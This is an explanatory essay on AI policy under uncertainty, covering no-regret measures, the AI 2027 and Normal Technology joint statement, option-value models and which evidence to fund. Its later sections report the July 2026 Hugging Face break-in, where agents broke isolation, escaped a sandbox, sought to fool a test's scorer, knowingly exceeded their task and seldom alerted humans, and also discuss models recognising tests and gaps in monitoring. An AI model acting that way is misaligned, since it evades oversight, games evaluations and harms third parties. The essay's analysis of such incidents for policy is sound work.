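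A government could still intervene to prevent a biological attack after someone gets a recipe for a pathogen from an AI model, because the attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), by the same two researchers, recommends that suppliers screen orders for synthetic biology products and that governments track access to dangerous materials. These checks also work against an attacker who learned the recipe from a textbook, so they are worthwhile even on the sceptic's view.

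Kapoor and Narayanan draw their evidence on cyberattacks from history. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Attackers could use these programs, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems and repaired many of the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They would extend AI-assisted security testing to such places and pay experts to report flaws in their software.

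The rival approach is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI. Kapoor and Narayanan object that it relies on a single barrier. They estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction would delay access only by that long. That delay could still matter a great deal to a hospital that needs to repair its software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

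"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides resilience policies into four groups and describes three as no-regret. These three cover protecting democratic institutions, building technical and government expertise, and practical steps such as early warning systems and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes open model releases and competition between regulators, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They argue that governments should pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for competing regulators, which a legislature can merge, but it works much less well for open releases, which are irreversible.

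Recovery plans are no use after a disaster that nobody survives, so the worried camp needs prevention as well.

### The joint statement of 2025

Two publications from April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027*, had come to represent the opposing camps. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In July 2025, people from both sides met for a two-day workshop to look for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen). Asterisk published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

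They still disagree about the long run. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They believe strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, which limits how fast anyone could build it. The other three think AI systems could speed up their own development in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect other controls to help manage AI even if alignment remains unsolved, but Kokotajlo's team expects those controls to fail as systems become more superhuman.

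Their policy list is nevertheless specific. Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe. Independent auditors should test models during training and at its end. The law should protect whistleblowers more strongly and give outside safety researchers a safe harbour from legal action over their tests. Governments should build their own technical expertise. Nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres, and everyone should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

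The reasons behind these demands differ. If Kokotajlo is right, disclosure could warn the public that a company is automating its own research and that AI capabilities are about to rise very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a surge will happen, but they want better evidence of how people use AI and how it fails. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous. In the sum above, most of the benefit comes from B for the sceptics and from q × r × D for the worried.

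One shared forecast was that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The proposals for audits and incident reports have held up better because they never depended on that forecast.

The statement has only six signatories, and all of them already favoured some regulation. Scher, who expects superintelligent AI to go catastrophically wrong, may consider the list far too short. In 2024, Arnold and Toner quoted a technology executive who opposed regulating AI until it had caused "meaningful harm". A minister who adopts the list will have support from both sides of one important dispute but will still face opposition.

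### Agreeing without shared reasons

Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people settle on a particular result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principles. For example, some people support laws to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. The law can pass without anyone deciding which reason is correct.

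A harder case was the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for America's federal courts. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its seven members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted it to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had detailed enough evidence to identify them. The commission therefore started from the average sentences judges had imposed and gave specific reasons where it departed from them.

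Sunstein sees several advantages in agreements of this kind. People who lose an argument over one case don't have to give up their deepest beliefs and may win the next one. Busy officials can decide without first settling a philosophical question, and the law can change as people learn more. But agreement doesn't make a rule good. A ban on working before the age of twenty would be unjust and inefficient even if everyone understood it in the same way.

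The method works only if the parties agree on something concrete. Sunstein notes that legislators often agree that a regulation should be "reasonable" and leave others to decide what that means. An AI law that required developers to be "responsible" would have the same defect. Both camps would have something definite to accept or reject if the law instead required a developer to report, within three days, any case in which its agent entered another organisation's computers without permission.

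People who support a measure for different reasons can still disagree later about how it should work or whether to keep it. Kapoor might want the reporting form to cover failures in hospitals and banks, while Kokotajlo might care more about an agent that tried to escape during a private test. If five years passed without a major incident, the sceptics might want to close the office, while the worried might say that the danger was still to come. If the law set a date for review, both sides would at least have a fixed time to debate this.

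### Hidden costs

Measures that most views support can still be hard to adopt. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours. They blame the government's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating its agencies. Climate planners have run into similar obstacles. PANORAMA's *Selection of no-regret adaptation measures* lists barriers including institutional and legal constraints and shortages of money, technology and information.

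Ranger and colleagues warn in a footnote that their "no-regrets" options may still involve regrets over cost or other investments. A billion dollars spent on AI auditors might have done more good in a vaccine programme, so a government should include the value of the best alternative use of the money in C.

An evaluation can also make people too confident. Suppose 10 of every 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and an audit catches half of them. If companies use each model in one place, the audit cuts the number of places with a flawed model from 10 to 5. But if they trust the audit's certificate enough to use each certified model in three places, the number rises to 15. An audit that catches half the flaws increases the danger whenever a pass more than doubles a model's use. This does not justify abandoning audits, but the certificate should list what the auditors couldn't test. Users should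 also hear the joint statement's warning that evaluations often miss misalignment.

Compliance costs tend to favour large companies. A $2 million audit would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 million a year, and 0.01% if it earns $20 billion. Exempting small developers would spare them this expense, but it becomes riskier as falling training costs allow small firms to build more capable models. Paying for small firms' audits out of public funds would cost more than exempting them, but their models would still be audited. Competition also matters for safety, since many products built on the same model share its weaknesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

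Political attention is limited as well. A legislature that has passed a reporting law may feel that it has dealt with AI and ignore the subject for years. Whether this is a loss depends on what the legislature would otherwise have done. In 2024, Arnold and Toner observed that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and made little progress on them. If the realistic alternative is no law at all, passing a modest law does little to prevent a stronger one. It could even help, because incident reports give supporters of the stronger law better evidence. The objection is more serious after a major accident, when legislators may briefly be willing to go further.

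The most serious objection is that measures acceptable to everyone may be too weak if the worried experts are right. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that control without alignment is enough and that governments need not prepare for dangers that aren't yet immediate. In the invented table, Prepare cuts the loss in the irreversible future from 100 to 70. That reduction is worth having, but the remaining loss is still a disaster. A worried official should therefore treat the agreed list as a minimum.

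The usual reply is that supporting a modest measure doesn't prevent anyone from asking for more. The people who signed the joint statement have still argued for different policies. In 2026, the AI Futures Project published its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, while Kapoor and Narayanan argued against licensing and restrictions on open models. A government can also prepare stronger powers alongside the agreed measures, as the proposal Radical Optionality recommends.

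This reply assumes that there will be time to do more. If a legislature created a reporting office in 2027 and the office took two years to open, it would have about a year of records by 2030, the median date Kokotajlo gave for strong AGI. Someone who shares his forecast should start with the measures that take effect fastest. Whistleblower protection could begin the day the law comes into force, while training a new profession of AI auditors would take years.

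## Deciding whether to act now or wait

A minister who wants a stricter rule than most views support, such as a licence for the most capable models, also has to decide whether to impose it now or wait a year or two in the hope of better evidence. Economists began to study this kind of choice in the 1970s, in work on land.

### What an open choice is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that nobody could restore once it was developed. To use invented numbers, suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 60. The untouched valley is worth either 20 or 90, with equal odds, and a survey next year will show which. A planner who compares averages builds the dam today, because 60 is more than the valley's average value of 55.

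A planner who waits does better. If the valley turns out to be worth 20, she builds the dam a year late and gets 57 instead of 60. If it turns out to be worth 90, she keeps it. On average she gets 0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × 90 = 73.5. Without the survey, waiting would have been worth only 57, so the prospect of learning adds 16.5. This is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until she knows more. It doesn't depend on her being risk-averse, since the calculation uses plain averages.

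*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value differs from the value of information, which here is the value of the survey. The survey improves the planner's result by 13.5, because without it she would have built at once and got 60.

Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year as Arrow and Fisher and called it the irreversibility effect: people who expect to learn more should take fewer steps now that they can't take back. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, reviews the later work, which found that the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. The planner who expects news should choose the first step with the highest total of two things:

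value of the step without the news + what the news will be worth after that step

Building the dam scores 60 + 0, because survey results are of no use once the valley is flooded. Waiting scores 57 + 16.5. The prospect of learning therefore favours caution only when the cautious first step leaves more room to use what people learn.

### Irreversibility cuts both ways

At first sight this is an argument for restraining AI, since a legislature can repeal a licensing law but nobody can undo an extinction.

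But precaution can be hard to undo as well. De Lara cites economists who made this point about environmental precautions, which have sunk costs that can't be recovered if the danger proves small. The OECD's account of option value in cost-benefit analysis also notes that policy costs may be irreversible, for example when a firm buys equipment with only one use. Business economists study the same effect in investment decisions, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how their version relates to the one about wilderness. A company that isn't sure of demand can gain by postponing a factory it could never resell. Similarly, a government that isn't sure of a danger can gain by postponing a rule that forces companies to spend money they can't recover.

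AI rules could also do permanent damage beyond companies' financial losses. If a halt delays a medicine by three years, repealing it won't help the patients who died in the meantime. A careful developer that stops and is overtaken by a careless rival may not regain its lead, or the influence over safety standards that came with it. And once an agency has hired a large staff of inspectors, they will have reasons to keep it open.

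These losses are usually smaller and more likely than a catastrophe. An official who treats only one of the two as irreversible omits part of the option value from the calculation.

### A two-period example

This example uses invented numbers. A new kind of AI is dangerous with probability p. If it is dangerous, it does 100 units of harm if nobody restrains it. A strict rule reduces that to 20, but the rule does 8 units of harm itself, whether or not the danger is real. If the government waits a year, researchers have an 80% chance of discovering a real danger and never raise a false alarm. But a dangerous system has a 20% chance of doing its harm during that year.

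Acting now has an expected loss of 8 + 20p.

Waiting costs nothing if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, there is a 20% chance of losing 100 during the year. Otherwise researchers find the danger 80% of the time and the government imposes the rule, for a total loss of 28, and 20% of the time they miss it and society loses 100. The expected loss from waiting on a dangerous technology is therefore:

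0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 100) = 53.92

If the technology is dangerous with probability p, waiting has an expected loss of 53.92p. The two policies have the same expected loss when 8 = 33.92p, so acting now is better if p is above 23.6%.

If the government could learn nothing by waiting, the rule would be the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeded 10%. The chance to learn raises the threshold for adopting it now to 23.6%. An official who puts the danger at 15% expects to lose 15 if there is never a rule, 11 if she adopts one now, and about 8.1 if she waits and adopts it only after an alarm. If the year passes with neither an alarm nor a disaster, her estimate should fall below 3%, and she does not need to adopt the rule.

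With s for the chance of discovering a real danger and h for the chance that the harm comes first, acting now wins when

p > 8 ÷ (80 − 72 × s × (1 − h))

as long as h is above zero. (If it were zero, the government could always impose the same rule a year later and lose nothing.)

| Chance that harm comes first | Bar if researchers find 20% of dangers | If they find 50% | If they find 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
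| 5% | 12.1% | 17.5% | 31.6% |
| 20% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 15.6% |

An official who puts the danger at 20% should wait in the base case, but only narrowly, because waiting has an expected loss of 10.8, compared with 12 for acting now. If she comes to believe that the harm has a 50% chance of arriving before the wait ends, or that researchers would find only half of real dangers, she should act now, even if her estimate of the danger stays at 20%. Amodei's warning about swarms of agents within six to twelve months implies that h is high for a one-year wait, while Narayanan's view that effects take decades implies that it is low. An official at 5% should not adopt the rule in any of these nine cases.

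In the table, the discovery rate affects the threshold for acting now more when the danger is slow to arrive. If the chance of harm during the wait is 5%, increasing the discovery rate from 20% to 80% raises the threshold by almost 20 percentage points. If the chance of harm is 50%, the same increase raises it by less than five points, because the discovery often comes too late to use.

Some of the other assumptions matter more than they appear to. If harm were ten times as large both with and without the rule, the bar would fall from 23.6% to 2.7%. If the rule proved so hard to repeal that it cost 16 instead of 8, the bar would rise to 41%. It would also rise to 41% if the rule still cost 8 but made the country lose its lead, so that careless rivals did harm of 60 instead of 20. False alarms matter less. If researchers wrongly condemned one safe technology in ten, the bar would be 21.7%.

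The example also assumes that evidence arrives by itself at a fixed rate during the year's wait. Two economic models of AI differ on whether it does.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have unknown harmful uses, and if so, a disaster will reveal them at an unpredictable date. The disaster does damage in every industry that uses the new technology, and some of those industries cannot switch back. People learn about the risk only as years pass without a disaster, each making them a little more confident that the technology is safe.

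In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, people initially see a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to let industries adopt the technology gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do least damage, and typically to speed up later. They assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times an industry's output and that an industry has a 50% chance of being stuck with the technology. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, or almost 60 if the new one improves by 3.8%.

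The counterintuitive result that a technology should spread more slowly if it improves faster comes from assuming that damage grows with capability, so that faster improvement also means more harm if the technology goes wrong. And when benefits grow quickly far into the future, a short delay gives up only a small part of the total. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) instead holds damage fixed at its starting level. Faster improvement then justifies faster adoption, and the whole process takes much less time.

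In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with industries where it does great public harm among the first. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that spreads disinformation. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

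In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, which Gans (2024) calls "lab learning". *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* also considers the case where harms surface only through use. In that case, wider adoption of AI in the first period makes people more likely to find out before the second whether it is harmful.

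An invented case shows how much this matters. Full use of an AI product brings a benefit of 10 a year and, if the product is harmful, damage of 40 a year. There are two years, and without any learning it is worth using if the chance of harm is below 25%. One official puts the chance at 20% and another at 26%. If a laboratory can study the product, it detects a real harm 80% of the time within the first year. If only use teaches, the chance of detecting a real harm equals the share of possible users who adopt. Following Gans's set-up, the best share in the first year is:

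| Chance of harm | Reversible, learn from use | Reversible, learn in the lab | Permanent, learn from use | Permanent, learn in the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 26% | 100% | 0% | 47% | 0% |

When adoption is permanent, the 20% official should hold the product back entirely if a laboratory can test it, but release it to two-thirds of users if the only way to learn about it is to use it. The 26% official would never release it if she couldn't learn more. If she can learn from its use, she should release it to everyone when she can withdraw it later and to nearly half of users when she can't, because a good first year would justify full use in the second.

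Acemoglu and Lensman worry that schools may be unable to give up language models even after the harm to learning becomes clear. Gans suggests that an early test might detect students' loss of motivation but miss the later benefit of personal tuition, which would delay a harmless product. Both effects are plausible, and the choice between the two papers' models depends on what a trial in a few schools could reveal.

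Neither model describes extinction well. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, an industry that stays with the old technology escapes the disaster, but it would not escape an AI system that killed people everywhere. In Gans's model, people observe the harm and then decide what to do next year. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument for learning by doing is a good one for harms like these, where early damage is local and survivable, but not for finding out whether an AI system can kill everyone.

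Laboratory testing is then the only safe way to learn, but it works poorly if models recognise tests, as Bengio and colleagues reported. Tests can also cause harm outside the laboratory. OpenAI learned about the danger when agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) let people learn from testing and deployment at the same time, and derive a cap on how fast a technology may scale up.

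### Should evidence come first?

The same disagreement appears in politics in a less mathematical form. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should leave existing regulation alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Seventeen researchers, led by Rishi Bommasani and including Narayanan, took the more careful position that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies.

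*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and argues against them. Its main objection is that the available evidence is a biased sample. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers study what they can measure, so a model's openly prejudiced statements get more attention than its subtler biases. Technology companies also fund or employ much of the field. And some systems work well until they suddenly fail. Engineers became less attentive to warnings about the Challenger space shuttle partly because its earlier launches had succeeded.

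Waiting won't correct this bias if companies have reasons to stay ignorant. Casper and colleagues quote standard legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. An engineer who follows that advice would not report by email that a model had tried to leave its sandbox. In the two-period example, s could stay near zero for years.

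Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a food law bans an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they do it, as when a law requires a nutrition label. The paper accepts that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it treats poor understanding as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since those rules produce the missing evidence. It lists 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing power and shutdown procedures, and letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By the paper's count, the United States had fully met one of these goals in February 2025, by having a government AI institute.

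Bommasani's group also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Requiring a reporting form commits a government to much less than a licence or a halt does, so both groups could support a law that required one. People who dislike strict rules have a particular reason to want such a law, because better records could make strict rules harder to justify. If better records raised the discovery rate from 50% to 80% in the base case above, the chance of danger needed to justify the strict rule would rise from 15.6% to 23.6%.

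Casper and colleagues are less convincing about downsides. They call the downside of registering models practically negligible, which is fair, but the same isn't true of outside assessments. They answer the fear of a slippery slope by saying that reports will lead to stricter rules only if they persuade policymakers, which is how it should work. A company might still reply that a frightening report can persuade legislators even if it is wrong.

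They also accuse five of Bommasani's co-authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that regulation might affect, and note that the article later added a general statement about unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about such ties, though they don't weaken the argument.

The case for waiting until harm is demonstrated is stronger where a government can make somebody pay for it afterwards. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that policies that apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. A court can base damages on what happened instead of having to guess beforehand, as a regulator must. This advantage disappears if the damage exceeds the company's assets or there is nobody left to sue.

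### The control dilemma

A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what needs changing. By the time they know, companies, customers and other industries depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. The British scholar David Collingridge described this control dilemma in 1980. Gans gives the example of nuclear power, where military needs influenced which reactor designs the industry developed. Designs that might have been safer and more efficient were neglected, and later builders were left with the earlier choice. He suggests that governments fund several approaches to AI at once, so that they can switch if the leading one proves harmful.

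Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) conclude in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention can weaken as evidence accumulates. Closing a border at the first reports of a new disease may stop it, but achieves little once the disease is everywhere, however much doctors have learned by then. Kolt and colleagues expect the same of AI systems that spread quickly and connect to one another. For instance, regulators might need to act on a flaw in a popular automated trading tool before the losses are visible.

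The comparison works only for harms that spread. If an AI product gives bad medical advice in one hospital, a regulator can deal with it just as well after waiting for a year of records. Kolt and colleagues also want rules that adapt to changing conditions, which matters because early rules are the most likely to be wrong.

People who argue against waiting for proof like to cite the history of tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who had helped British American Tobacco delay regulation as its head of research, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay", as Casper and colleagues recount. The case is strong evidence that an industry can misuse the language of science, but weaker evidence for acting on forecasts. By 1965 researchers had already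 linked smoking to cancer in large numbers of patients, and the tobacco companies were denying that evidence. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophe doesn't exist yet.

Ozone depletion is closer to AI in this respect. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. So a forecast can justify looking for evidence of harm even when it is too speculative to justify a ban.

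On the other side, Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some of the missing inventions might have helped patients, and no later change in the law would have helped those who needed them at the time. A count of patents doesn't measure how many patients lost out, or how many escaped a faulty device. The case is also awkward for people who prefer liability to advance rules, because the prospect of paying for harm after it happened deterred the inventors. A government that waits for demonstrated harm and relies on the courts may therefore discourage innovation too, without preventing the first disaster.

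## Deciding which evidence to pay for

A government can pay for tests, investigations and research on AI instead of waiting for evidence to appear, and it can keep safeguards in force in the meantime. The value of information is how much officials can expect a piece of evidence to improve their decision, and it is the most they should pay for that evidence.

### What certainty would be worth

Suppose a perfect study could tell the four officials from the invented loss table which future they face. They would choose Wait in the mild future and lose 0, License in the correctable one and lose 10, and Halt in the irreversible one and lose 35. Nobody knows beforehand what the study will find, so each official weights those losses by her own probabilities:

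value of certainty = best expected loss now − (0 × p₁ + 10 × p₂ + 35 × p₃)

The third official's best choice, License, has an expected loss of 17.80. With the study her expected loss would be 0.40 × 10 + 0.20 × 35 = 11, so certainty is worth 6.80 to her. If each point stood for $1 billion, she should pay up to $6.8 billion for it. (The last column below is for a less reliable test.)

| Mild / correctable / irreversible | Choice now | Expected loss now | Expected loss with certainty | Value of certainty | Value of imperfect test |
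|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | Wait | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.01 | Prepare | 3.85 | 1.25 | 2.60 | 0.44 |
| 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | License | 17.80 | 11.00 | 6.80 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 / 0.10 / 0.85 | Halt | 35.00 | 30.75 | 4.25 | 0.59 |

A study that settled the question would be worth least to a sceptic who is already nearly certain, because it would almost surely confirm her view and would not change her choice. It would be worth most to an official whose estimate of the risk is in the middle, because she could be wrong in either direction.

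A minister who can't tell which adviser to believe should value evidence even more. If he thinks the first and last officials are equally likely to be right, his probabilities are 0.52, 0.055 and 0.425. He would choose License, with an expected loss of about 25.9. Certainty would be worth about 10.5 to him, more than twice its value to the more worried adviser and 35 times its value to the sceptic. A ministry that lets its most confident experts set the research budget will therefore spend too little.

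### Whether a result could change the choice

Real evidence is less reliable. Suppose a test raises the alarm 10% of the time in the mild future, 50% in the correctable one and 80% in the irreversible one. After an alarm, the third official would put the chances at 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and she would still choose License. After an all-clear, she would put them at about 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07 and switch to Prepare, which would then have an expected loss of 10.87, against 13.53 for License. She expects an all-clear 60% of the time, so the test is worth 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60.

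An alarm would not change any of the four officials' choices, so all of the test's value comes from an all-clear, which would move the second official to Wait and the fourth to License. The sceptic would choose Wait after either result, so the test is worth nothing to her, although certainty would be worth 0.30. Officials who think of tests only as alarms may overlook the value of an all-clear, though an alarm could matter more with other numbers.

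Before paying for a study, an official can write down what she would do after each possible result. If she would do the same thing in every case, the study can't improve her own decision, though it might still help persuade a legislature. The result also has to arrive in time. A one-in-four chance that it arrives too late lowers the test's value to the third official from 1.60 to 1.20.

### Four kinds of evidence

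| Evidence | What it can settle | How a sceptic may discount a bad result | How a worried expert may discount a good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | That a model can do a dangerous task in a test | Real attackers face obstacles that the test left out | The testers failed to bring out the ability |
| Alignment tests | That a model misbehaves in a particular situation | The situation was contrived | The model recognised the test |
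| Incident investigations | What happened and which safeguards failed | The cause was carelessness, which the company can correct | Nobody noticed the worse incidents |
| Forecasting questions chosen as cruxes | Whose expectations about the next few years were better | One event is weak evidence about extinction | The danger comes later |

A model that carries out an attack in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails might still succeed under other conditions. This matters most for alignment tests, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only there. Suppose recognition cuts the alarm rate in the irreversible future from 80% to 20%. If the third official knows this, she will choose License after either result, so the test is worth nothing to her. If she doesn't know, she will relax to Prepare after an all-clear, and her expected loss will be 19.20, compared with 17.80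 without the test.

Incident investigations can uncover causes that no tester thought to look for, but they can't show how common the incidents are. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies by the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log them systematically. Without such a log, a rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that people are watching them more closely.

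Crux questions cost little to ask, but answering a question that divides experts may do little to improve a decision. The worried participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' illustration starts at 25% and moves to either 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on the answer. If these are her probabilities for the irreversible future in the two-future loss table, she would start with Prepare, then switch to Wait after the reassuring answer or License after the worrying one. But learning the answer would reduce her expected loss by only about 0.32 points, compared with 10.25 for knowing for certain which future will occur. Either answer puts her just past a probability at which her best choice changes, so Prepare would still be nearly as good as the new choice.

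Two sides can also draw different conclusions from a result they both accept. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of irreversible harm at 1% and a worried colleague puts it at 20%, and then an AI system breaks out of a test. The sceptic thinks bad security could allow this even in a safe world, so she judges it only 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and her estimate rises to 1.2%. Her colleague judges it five times as likely in a dangerous world, and his estimate rises to 56%. Even if the sceptic accepted his ratio, her estimate would rise only to 4.8%. In the two-future table she would still choose Wait, while he would move from Prepare to License. Vox traces part of this pattern in the 2023 adversarial collaboration to a dispute over whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that humanity will survive alongside something smarter.

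### What investigators found at Hugging Face

Two accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face appeared on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), produced with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that the 700 or so attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated but had communicated with one another. The attackers mainly sought information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than the answers, which they could already produce. Some recorded that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

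The other account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), identifies failures by people as well as models. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of the team's finding, and testing resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, about a week after the main attack. It had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

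Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI therefore had evidence that could have changed its decision to resume testing, but the evidence did not reach the right people in a form they could use, and another evaluation would not have solved that problem.

### How the two sides read the incident

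OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Platformer reports that many observers were shocked that the agents almost never considered alerting a human. METR's search found only three to six examples.

Sceptics saw the incident as a badly run test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, who said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun of Cornell told Hindustan Times that OpenAI was advertising its technology's power by stressing the danger. Bloomberg's editors, in The Korea Times, attribute recent incidents mostly to flaws in oversight and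 engineering that known security practices can address.

The August findings support parts of both readings. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which supports the editors. But the agents got past a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and approved. Woodward's description, given in July, now looks too simple, because investigators have since reported that agents recognised they were exceeding their task. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, makes a fair case that the restrictions were inadequate, but he also writes that the agents coordinated as instructed, whereas both investigations found that they were supposed to work separately.

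Someone can accept the sceptics' account of the cause and still want stricter policy. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus stressed that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and that the system had not invented a goal of its own. He still called the break-in a wake-up call and proposed slowing down.

More argument about July is unlikely to settle whether poor security or rising capability was the main cause. If it was poor security, serious escapes should become rare once companies adopt standard controls, but if rising capability matters more, escapes should continue even at well-run companies. To test this, a government could pay outsiders to attack the improved controls each time a more capable model appears. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several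 new vulnerabilities. Their work showed that the monitoring still had gaps, but not whether agents would find and use them.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI changed its own practice first. It paused some training and now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using training and tests above a set level of capability. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This ties evidence directly to a decision, which OpenAI's practice did not do in May.

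Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of certain powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill apparently would not have covered it.

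The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute publish guidance on securing agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). In December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. The leading proposals included independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, all of which would supply evidence whichever side is right.

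### Checking that the decision-maker understands

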